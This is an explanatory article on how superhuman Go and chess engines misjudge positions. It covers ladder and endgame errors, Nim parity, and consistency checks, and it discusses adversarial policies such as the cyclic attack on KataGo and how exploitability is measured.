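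### Does self-play have to end in unexploitable play?

One argument holds that retraining on self-play must remove the program's weaknesses. If some strategy beat the program, the program would find it during self-play and start losing to itself, and training would then correct the weakness. The program would stop changing only once it played perfectly.

This is right for an idealised program that stores a separate value for every position in chess and keeps revisiting all of them. Positions one move from the end soon get their true values, then positions two moves from the end do, because the values they depend on are correct, and so on back to the start. A real program visits a tiny fraction of positions, and its network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one position can change the value the network gives another.

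Strategies can beat each other in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always learns the best reply to the opponent's latest strategy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new strategy beats the previous one but is no harder to beat. Learning the best reply to the average of all past play avoids this. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players do this in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time.

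Chess and Go have no hidden choices, so a perfect player never needs to randomise, but an imperfect player can still return to mistakes it had corrected. Suppose one version of a program loses to an opening trap. The next version learns to set the trap and a later one learns the refutation, so the program stops setting it. The trap then disappears from the recent games, and the program may forget the refutation as training on other positions changes the shared weights. A new version can therefore beat its predecessor and still lose to a trap that a much earlier version could refute. AlphaGo got some protection from this by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network only against the current best one, and accepted it if it won at least 55% of 400 games.

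The theoretical guarantees for practical programs are much weaker than Robinson's result. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no guarantee of global convergence once a program stops storing a separate value for each situation. Miłosz and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Ota and colleagues for a method that limits how far the policy moves at each step and rewards variety. The proof guarantees convergence only for a program that starts close to an equilibrium.

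A rising rating also doesn't show that a program is close to unexploitable. Exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than against perfect play. If an opponent can force a program into one line that it always loses, when perfect play would have won, the program's exploitability is as high as it can be, even if it wins every other game.

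## Where do strong engines misjudge positions in ordinary play?

Even when nobody has trained an adversary against them, engines misjudge positions in ordinary games, composed problems and endgames whose results are known. These errors have four main causes: the kind of position is rare in the training data, its result depends on a long sequence of exact moves, the result follows a pattern that is hard for a network to learn, or the result depends on a rule that rarely matters. Many errors have more than one cause.

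### Ladders and other long sequences

The ladder is one of the first tactics a Go beginner learns. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender adds a stone to gain another, and the attacker reduces the group to one again, repeating the same shape diagonally across the board. The attacker captures the group if the ladder reaches the edge. But if it first runs into one of the defender's stones, even a single stone on the far side of the board, the group escapes and the attacker's stones are usually left badly weakened.

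*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) lists known weaknesses of Go programs, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu. It reports that programs misread ladders even with thousands of playouts per move. People can follow a ladder by eye because it has almost no side branches. But a ladder can run for dozens of moves, and MCTS averages the evaluations along the way, so it is slow to correct a wrong early estimate. Suppose the network rates 40 positions along a ladder at +0.5 and gives the true value, −0.9, only at the next one. After 41 visits, the average is still +0.47. After another 100 visits to the end of the ladder, it is −0.50.

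KataGo's remedy is a separate, hand-written routine that reads out ladders and passes the answer to the network as an input. But a network can learn simple ladders without this help. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes a test of Leela Zero, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero with no ladder input, on 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether a stone blocked the ladder's path. Without search, the network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a 39.7% probability when the path was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked.

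Wang and colleagues also built a Go position by hand that is easy for people and hard for KataGo. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining them, which traps a large white group. If White plays into the gap between two columns, Black must join those two at once. Otherwise, Black can join any pair. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because it must follow the plan for so long without a mistake. A program that answers each of ten threats correctly 95% of the time answers all ten correctly only 60% of the time. The position also looks nothing like a real game, so its rarity may contribute.

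Leela has missed long wins in chess too. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position from a game against Stockfish in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela examined more than a million positions without finding the mate, which a conventional alpha-beta search would find almost instantly. Zhou and Riis blame the policy network for misdirecting the search. But the network gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, its second-highest, so at least part of the failure must have come from later in the line.

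### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

Lee had lost the first three games of the 2016 match, and AlphaGo's evaluation had it ahead in the fourth when he played move 78, a wedge between black stones in the centre. DeepMind later said AlphaGo had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. A search hardly examines a move with such a low probability.

During the game, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter that the mistake was AlphaGo's reply, move 79. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and its estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several poor moves and resigned.

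The low probability that the policy network gave the wedge explains why AlphaGo had not prepared for it, but not the next eight moves, because once the wedge was on the board, the search no longer needed the policy network to suggest it. The value network must have misjudged many of the positions that followed, and the search did not get far enough to correct it. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, has since used the term "delusions" for such errors, in which the program is systematically wrong about who is winning for many moves.

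### Positions that seldom come up in training

Go programs occasionally overlook that one side can capture a very large group on the next move, even though an intermediate player would notice. The known cases arise in slightly unusual situations. Network design may contribute. Wu explains in an interview with Go Magic that each layer in the AlphaZero design combines only neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. As a remedy, KataGo uses a hand-written routine that counts the liberties and gives the network the result.

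The Flying Dagger is a family of very complicated corner openings associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. In some lines, a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Self-play may rarely produce these moves, so KataGo's developers added many variations to the training data. According to Wang and colleagues, other programs still play some of the lines badly.

In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Programs don't normally train against this strategy. It sometimes beats them, but not reliably, because they have most of the game to find, by chance, a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

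All the remedies so far required somebody to notice the weakness first, which is harder when the error is deep in a line that both sides usually avoid. In 2026, KataGo's developers extended their analysis of 9×9 openings, increasing the stored data by about 70%. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that some evaluations flipped from winning to losing, apparently all in fairly deep positions. No major opening rated a confident draw in the earlier analysis turned out to be lost.

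### Chess endgames with known answers

Endgame tablebases list the exact result of every chess position with few pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to check Leela's moves in nine endgames with three or four pieces, including kings. They tested about 20.7 million positions in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

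In the four-piece endgames, a network from very early in training made mistakes in 10% of positions without search, and a strong one in 0.23%. Searching 400 positions per move cut these rates to 0.8% and 0.003%. In a thesis on the same experiments, Haque (2021) added a sample of 830,716 positions with queen and rook against queen. The strong network made these mistakes:

| Search per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
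|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Going from four pieces to five raised the error rate eightfold without search and about seventyfold with the largest search. Some of that increase may come from Haque's choice of a five-piece endgame with many long wins.

Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions by the number of plies to checkmate. For draws, they used the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. Without search, the network made the most mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions had, even when checkmate was close. With 400 positions of search, that pattern disappeared, and mistakes remained only where checkmate was far away. Rarity therefore seems to explain many of the network's mistakes, while distance seems to explain more of the mistakes that search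 doesn't fix. The evidence for rarity is indirect, because the researchers counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

One of the remaining mistakes comes from an ending where each player has a pawn. White can win by racing to make a queen. Black makes one too, but White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The network evaluates the early positions as close to a draw and gives White a winning evaluation only about 15 plies into the line. Until it has run about 2,700 simulations, Leela's search chooses a king move that only draws.

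A larger search can also choose a worse move than a smaller one. In one five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, drawing moves with 37 to 80,187, and a winning move again with more. Such cases are rare, but they show that this effect, called pathology, occurs in a strong engine as well as in the simple models Beal and Nau studied.

### Patterns that are hard for a network to learn

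An AlphaZero-style program can fail to learn Nim, even though the game has a simple solution. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, shows who should win. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. If the last heap has one more counter, the player to move wins by removing that counter.

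The result thus depends on parity, or whether a count is odd or even. Parity is hard to learn because partial information may be useless. You can still get a good idea of who is ahead in chess with a corner of the board covered, but if one heap is covered in a row of one-counter heaps, the others give no indication of who is winning.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, starting with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. It ran 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move, respectively. They then checked its networks against the known solution:

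| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the policy network picked a winning move hardly more often than a random choice would. The program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. A program's self-play rating can therefore rise even when its evaluator is little better than guessing.

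The value network's accuracy figures need careful interpretation. In the five-heap game, 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that always predicted a win would be right 90% of the time. With seven heaps, it would be right more than 92% of the time. The trained network was much less accurate, perhaps because lost positions are far more common in its self-play games than among all possible positions. The policy network's results are clearer evidence that the program had not learned the rule.

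Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, after which neither side has a real choice. A program can become a champion by memorising that one move. An expert has to handle any number of one-counter heaps, taking two counters from the larger heap if that number is even and one if it is odd.

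Self-play makes parity harder to learn because the early games are full of mistakes, so their results are often the wrong labels for the positions. Zhou and Riis had earlier found that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing at parity. A poor value network then gives the search no useful guidance, and training stalls.

The newest version of the Nim paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). Riis has also found a partial solution to the problem. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network can learn to play if it also sees the previous position. If every column was even before the opponent moved, any imbalance comes from the one heap that changed. The network then has to learn how to undo one change, which is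 much easier than finding the parity of the whole board. As with KataGo's ladder input, the network improved because it was given a better input.

Parity matters less in chess, and search usually makes up for the network's errors. Zhou and Riis composed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50% and the winning move 21%. The value network rated the winning move far higher, and the search switched to it after examining a few positions.

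Near the end of a Go game, the board may split into many small fights, and the best move depends on exactly how much each is worth. *Analysing KataGo* tested the engine on 22 composed problems of this kind, which White can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As the search increased to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, nearly all the visits went to a losing move. *Analysing KataGo* reports that the network had not learned the relative values of moves in long corridors and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. Search has little basis for choosing between winning and losing moves when they get almost the same value throughout the tree.

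### Fortresses and the fifty-move rule

An engine whose evaluator relies on material can misjudge a fortress, a position that the side with more material can't win. Suppose White is a bishop ahead but can make no progress. White is still a bishop ahead at the end of every line in a 30-ply search, so the score stays high. White can avoid repeating positions for a long time by shuffling pieces differently. The fifty-move rule, which few games reach, allows a player to claim a draw only after 100 plies (50 moves by each side) without a capture or pawn move. The engine therefore needs either a much deeper search or some way to recognise that the position is blocked.

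Engine builders have partly addressed this with hand-written rules. Stockfish's code gradually shrinks its score toward zero the longer the game goes without a capture or pawn move. This eventually corrects the evaluation of a fortress, but often too late to stop the engine from entering one.

The tablebase tests also don't show whether an engine can win within the fifty-move rule. Haque and colleagues counted any move as correct if it kept a theoretical win, even if it brought checkmate no closer. An engine could therefore shuffle its pieces for 50 moves, score perfectly and still only draw. They did not establish how often Leela would do so.

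### Finding errors without an answer key

For most chess positions, nobody knows the true result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, got round this by comparing evaluations that ought to agree. If they differ widely, at least one must be wrong. The researchers checked whether Leela's score changed when they did the following:

- Swapped the two sides' positions and colours.
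- Played the only legal move.
- Played the move that Leela itself recommended.
- Rotated or reflected a board without pawns or castling rights, on which direction makes no difference.

The first three checks used 400,000 positions from a game database, and the last used 200,000 randomly generated positions. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, and its scores ran from −1 to +1.

| Change | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
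|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the sides | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but a single one can lose a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

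Increasing the search eightfold cut failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the difference. If that trend continued, cutting failures a thousandfold would take roughly 2,000 to 500,000 times as much search. Random sampling also underestimates how bad the errors can get. When Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for inconsistent positions, the share with a difference above 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. Stockfish also failed some cases of every check, but its rates are not comparable with Leela's because the two engines use different scoring scales.

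These checks miss any error that affects both positions equally. If an engine misjudges a fortress by the same amount before and after a forced move, its two scores agree and the engine passes the check. The failure rates therefore give no upper limit on how often Leela is wrong.

### KataGo's handicap match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which means Black starts with two stones on the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, values this head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

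Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). In the second, he chose the Flying Dagger because its long sequences settle a large part of the board early and leave the program less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. He won the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*).

In a handicap game of Go, White is losing from the first move, so the value network may rate every reasonable move as nearly hopeless. Small errors in those ratings can then decide which move the program plays. KataGo's training uses widely varying komi, so it covers games in which one side starts far behind, but a head start in points differs from extra stones on the board.

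The evaluator's estimates are also based on the wrong opponent. KataGo's value network learned from self-play, and a copy of KataGo would rarely lose a 17-point lead. Against a human, White's chance is to reach positions where the human is likely to go wrong. The network has no training data on which positions those are, and the search favors Black's best replies over those a tired professional might choose.

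The result looks more like a limit of KataGo's strength than a blind spot. Shin did not win by repeating one trick, and he said that midway through the second game he thought he was losing. His lead shrank from about 17 points to 4.5 in that game and to 11.5 in the third, so KataGo appears to have outplayed him in both without catching up. Margins are only a rough guide, because a player who is ahead may give up points for safety and one who is behind may take risks that lose points. Shin's use of the Flying Dagger does not show that KataGo misjudged it either, since a smaller contest helps whoever is already ahead.

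Three games are too few to measure the difference in strength precisely, but they suggest that two stones can be enough for the best human to beat KataGo when it has only 20 seconds per move. Even a perfect player might not overcome that handicap against someone who makes few large mistakes. A blind spot, by contrast, would let an opponent win repeatedly from an even start with the same kind of position. The cyclic attack does this, even when players far weaker than Shin use it.

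## How can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a small Go program solely to beat KataGo. The program won almost every game against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet a beginner could beat the program. They attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time. KataGo's developers have since trained newer networks to resist the attack, so the win rates below apply to the KataGo of 2022.

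### What the attacker could use

The attacking program, or adversary, plays legal moves and can't interfere with KataGo in any other way. It can run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it can't read the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo gets at least this much access. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so a trick that works once is likely to work again.

A better Go program would also beat KataGo, but it wouldn't reveal a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used and checked whether players weaker than KataGo could beat the adversary. If they can, the adversary must be winning by exploiting something particular to KataGo.

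### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary trains much as AlphaZero does, except that it plays against KataGo instead of itself. Its network learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The search also treats the two sides differently. On its own turns, the adversary selects moves with a formula like AlphaGo Zero's. On KataGo's turns, it samples a reply from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. Suppose a trap fails against only one reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that found the reply would spend most of its visits there and reject the trap. The adversary's search gives the trap a 98% chance of working, so it values the trap at +0.96 on a scale from −1 to +1. Searching against one fixed set of replies made Ataraxos play worse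 at Stratego, because other opponents replied differently, but it helps the adversary because KataGo is its only opponent.

This search is an exact model of KataGo only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits could need about 2.5 million network evaluations for one move. Wang and colleagues used the faster version for most of their experiments.

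The adversary's network starts with random weights, so it would lose every early game against a strong KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. For their main attack, they began with an early KataGo network as small as the adversary's own. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, they replaced its opponent with a later network. After eleven networks, they kept the strongest one as the opponent and gradually increased its search from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

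This took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. It used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, a larger share than for games because KataGo's long searches made the later games take more compute.

### The pass attack

The first adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of their games when KataGo played without search. The adversary takes one corner of the board, lets KataGo surround nearly everything else, and leaves a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. It then passes, KataGo passes too, which ends the game, and the adversary wins on points.

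*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains how the scoring rule lets a weak player win. People would remove the weak player's scattered stones as dead, but the computer rules remove a stone only if it is certain to die even when the opponent stops defending. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so a few stray stones that KataGo could have captured by playing on can cancel most of its territory.

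Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 135 points. KataGo passed in 247 of the games and lost all 247. The adversary's much smaller network put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions if it trains on them.

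KataGo misjudged the position under the rules it was playing by. Some Go players objected that the result was a quirk of computer scoring, since KataGo would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules used, and that its options for human-style play were switched off. The attack is still weak evidence about superhuman play, because KataGo without search is only about as strong as a weak professional, and a search of 32 visits per move was enough to stop the attack.

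A simple patch also stopped the adversary. Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched KataGo won 46% of its games against the original, a loss of about 30 Elo points.

The patch created a new, smaller weakness. In a seki, a local standoff, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo sometimes had to play there because it could not pass. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to win by setting up such standoffs.

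### The cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found the cyclic attack. In one game they analysed, the adversary played White against KataGo with 1,600 visits per move:

- **Moves 1–9.** White opens with poor moves. KataGo already estimates its own winning chance at over 90%.
- **Move 20.** White starts a small, square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. White's other moves stay near the edges, so Black gains control of the centre.
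- **Move 74.** White begins to surround the black stones around the dead group. This takes more than 100 moves, during which those black stones join into a ring.
- **Move 189.** Until now, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won easily. KataGo plays elsewhere, and White's move makes the capture unavoidable.
- **The last 109 moves.** Black has no way to recover, and White wins.

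The dead white stones occupy space inside the ring that Black could have used to make eyes. Black can get that space back by capturing them, so the ring and the stones inside it are in a race. In this simplified, made-up position, X is Black, O is White, the dot is empty, and White's outer stones are safe:

```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O . X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
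```

The empty point is the last liberty of both the ring and the white stones inside. If White plays there, White captures all 16 stones of the ring. If Black plays there first, Black captures the eight stones inside, and the ring has room to live. A beginner can see that Black must move there now. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, for reasons given in the next section, so KataGo will probably play elsewhere.

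The adversary learned the ring attack in stages. After about 220 million training steps, it won by surrounding any large group with few liberties, often with many single stones nearby that KataGo could capture. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The ring attack became the adversary's main method at around 270 million steps, but the adversary needed nearly 500 million to win consistently against strong search. It can't use the attack on small boards and won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

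### How much search KataGo would need

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches against the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best human players at around 128 visits, so every row except the first describes a superhuman program. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on good home hardware. The adversary also beat the patched KataGo in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, so its success did not depend on the patch.

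More search clearly helps KataGo, but the results for 1 million and 10 million visits are too close to tell apart with 50 games each. KataGo also ran its largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit less useful.

To see how search helps, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. KataGo chose a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. These positions came from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. KataGo has to look further ahead to escape the final adversary. In that adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's games. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five last-chance positions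 from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions per move, so it doesn't seem to win by reading further ahead than KataGo. It also relies almost entirely on the ring to win. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has ten sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won seven by more than 100 points and one by 47.5, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

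### What KataGo's evaluator reported

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, in some games after swinging back and forth, and often just one move before the capture. By then the game had usually been lost for several moves. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

Search does little to correct this error, because the network gives the same wrong score to nearly every position between the last chance to escape and the capture. KataGo's estimated win probability doesn't reveal the error either, since it was also above 99% in many games that KataGo went on to win.

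### Amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, played two games against the cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public. Its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

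Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices, so no single rating scale can describe all these results. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, and far above every human.

The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because its search modeled their replies as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed the results much, since the attack also works poorly on some older KataGo networks. One of the weakest of these networks became harder to beat as the adversary trained longer. The researchers think this network, like a human beginner, makes many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save the group under attack.

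### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs without training against them. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and Facebook's ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Even top professionals would rarely win a game against either program. In its games against them, the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies.

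In a LessWrong comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player suggests that the figures are low because the adversary memorises specific move sequences that lead KataGo into a ring, and other programs leave those sequences early.

Results from human attackers fit this explanation. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. According to the team's *Human games* page, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the other game, he captured the ring but had fallen too far behind elsewhere to win. He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, and beat both Leela Zero and a newer KataGo network at 100,000 visits. He could adapt the strategy to each opponent, and he beat Leela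 Zero far more often than the adversary had, though most of his games against it were at a weaker setting.

Pelrine even beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Shin Jin-seo, a much stronger player, needed two extra stones to win his match against KataGo, so the difference comes from the strategy. Other people have since used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

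Finding the weakness was harder than using it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and thousands of people had played against it or analysed games with it, but nobody is known to have exploited the weakness before the adversary did. According to a comment on another LessWrong post, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, the method depended heavily on training against a near-perfect copy of the victim. Nobody can train against a copy of a human champion, so we can't tell whether people have similar blind spots.

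In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that players can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he explained that researchers first beat a strong program with a very weak one, and people then found they could do the same. They play chaotic moves, the program follows along, and it gradually loses, even with a nine-stone head start. Ke said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this when they played.

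Ke's description matches the cyclic attack, though the report doesn't mention a ring. Playing badly isn't enough to win. Wang and colleagues tried simple strategies such as random moves and moves along the edge, and none worked well once KataGo used even 4 visits of search. Ke's claim about AlphaGo is a guess, but the attack works against several similarly built programs.

### Exploitability as a measurement

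An adversary's win rate also puts a number on how exploitable its victim is. Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the mathematics. Let u be the result of a game from the opponent's side, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a player π,

exploitability(π) = ½ · (best possible u when π plays Black + best possible u when π plays White)

Perfect play scores 0 on this measure. The maximum is 1, for a player that the right opponent can always beat with either colour.

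Nobody can calculate the best possible opponent in Go, but if the policy π is fixed, finding that opponent is an ordinary single-player learning problem, and any opponent that training produces gives a lower bound on π's exploitability. If the colours are split evenly, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. At 10 million visits, the bound is only 0.44, but the true figure may be much higher because a stronger adversary might win more often.

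Timbers and colleagues tested their method in games where the exact answer is known. Against a poker player who acts at random, the best possible opponent scores 8,800 on the scale they used. Their method found an opponent that scored 7,960, while an earlier method that relies on a handwritten rule reached 5,690. A weak attack can therefore make a program look much safer than it is.

They also attacked a replica of AlphaZero, using a search that uses the opponent's policy much as Wang and colleagues' search does. In Go, their attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues' estimates of the replica's strength at 800 visits ranged from around the 300th-best player in the world to slightly superhuman, so it's less certain that this attack beat a superhuman program.

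Gleave and colleagues argue that two teams found distinct exploits in two programs, and that this is strong evidence of a weakness in the AlphaZero approach itself. A commenter on LessWrong asked how they knew the exploits were distinct, since Timbers and colleagues don't seem to describe how their attacker won. The objection is fair, because if both attackers used rings, the results would be evidence of one widespread blind spot, and we could infer less from them about how many others exist.

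### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

Players of similar strength can differ greatly in how exploitable they are. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, measured this in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. ByteRL, the 2022 champion, plays from its network without search. Rubin built an agent that tries out plans for its whole turn against several guesses of the opponent's hidden cards. With 64 guesses that treated all the cards available for the deck as equally likely, the agent scored 50.5% against ByteRL. It scored 56.6% when it based its guesses on the drafts of the competition's runner-up, and 59.6% when it knew the opponent's exact deck.

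Rubin then trained attackers against ByteRL and against two versions of the search agent, both of which knew the opponent's deck:

| Player under attack | Trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 guesses | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 guesses | 69.3% |

The attackers' win rates against ByteRL and the 16-guess agent differ by 28 percentage points. Rubin calls these players closely matched, but the agent that scored 50.5% used 64 guesses and did not know the deck, so they are only roughly matched in strength. The attackers won more often against the 64-guess version than the 16-guess one, so extra guesses did not make the agent safer.

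Rubin used an attack method that other researchers had developed against ByteRL. Search may make a player's weaknesses harder to find with that method without reducing their number, which could explain the 28-point gap. KataGo with search was also harder to exploit than KataGo without it, until the adversary had trained for long enough.

### Stones that should make no difference

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for positions that Go programs get wrong instead of training an opponent. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones in places that were already settled. They used KataGo with 800 visits as the reference evaluator, and counted a stone as meaningless if it changed the reference estimate of winning chance by no more than 10 percentage points. The attack succeeded if the program under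 test then misjudged the position or chose a move that lowered its winning chance by at least 50 percentage points.

KataGo, searching with 50 visits, was tested on altered positions from 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Adding two stones produced a badly wrong evaluation in 58% of the games and a losing move in 68%. With one stone, the figures were 53% and 21%. A game was counted if at least one failure was found in it. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, so the failures may be very rare among them.

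Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 failures from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could see that the chosen move was wrong every time the program had played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it had searched, because those mistakes were subtler.

Wang and colleagues object that the setup is unrealistic. KataGo's network also sees the recent moves, so adding stones gives it a false history in which it has just chosen a pointless move. And an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. They found that many attacks worked because the network relies heavily on the last move. When they averaged its output over two orderings of the same moves, one-stone attacks on the network without search still succeeded 58% of the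 time, down from 84%.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a program into these positions during a game. They also dismiss Wang and colleagues' early work, arguing that KataGo would have won under human scoring. This is true of the pass attack, but the cyclic attack wins under either kind of scoring.

### Is there a comparable attack on chess engines?

In chess, nobody appears to have published an adversary that reliably beats Stockfish or Leela at full strength while losing to amateurs. The closest results resemble Lan and colleagues' work. Fluri and colleagues, for example, used a genetic algorithm to find positions where Leela's evaluations contradicted each other, but had no way to force Leela into those positions in a game.

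Chess may be harder to attack than Go. A chess engine that misjudges a position can often still draw, while Go at normal komi has no draws. Stockfish's search also examines far more positions than KataGo's and follows captures to the end, so a large loss of material rarely goes undetected for long. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend testing other games.

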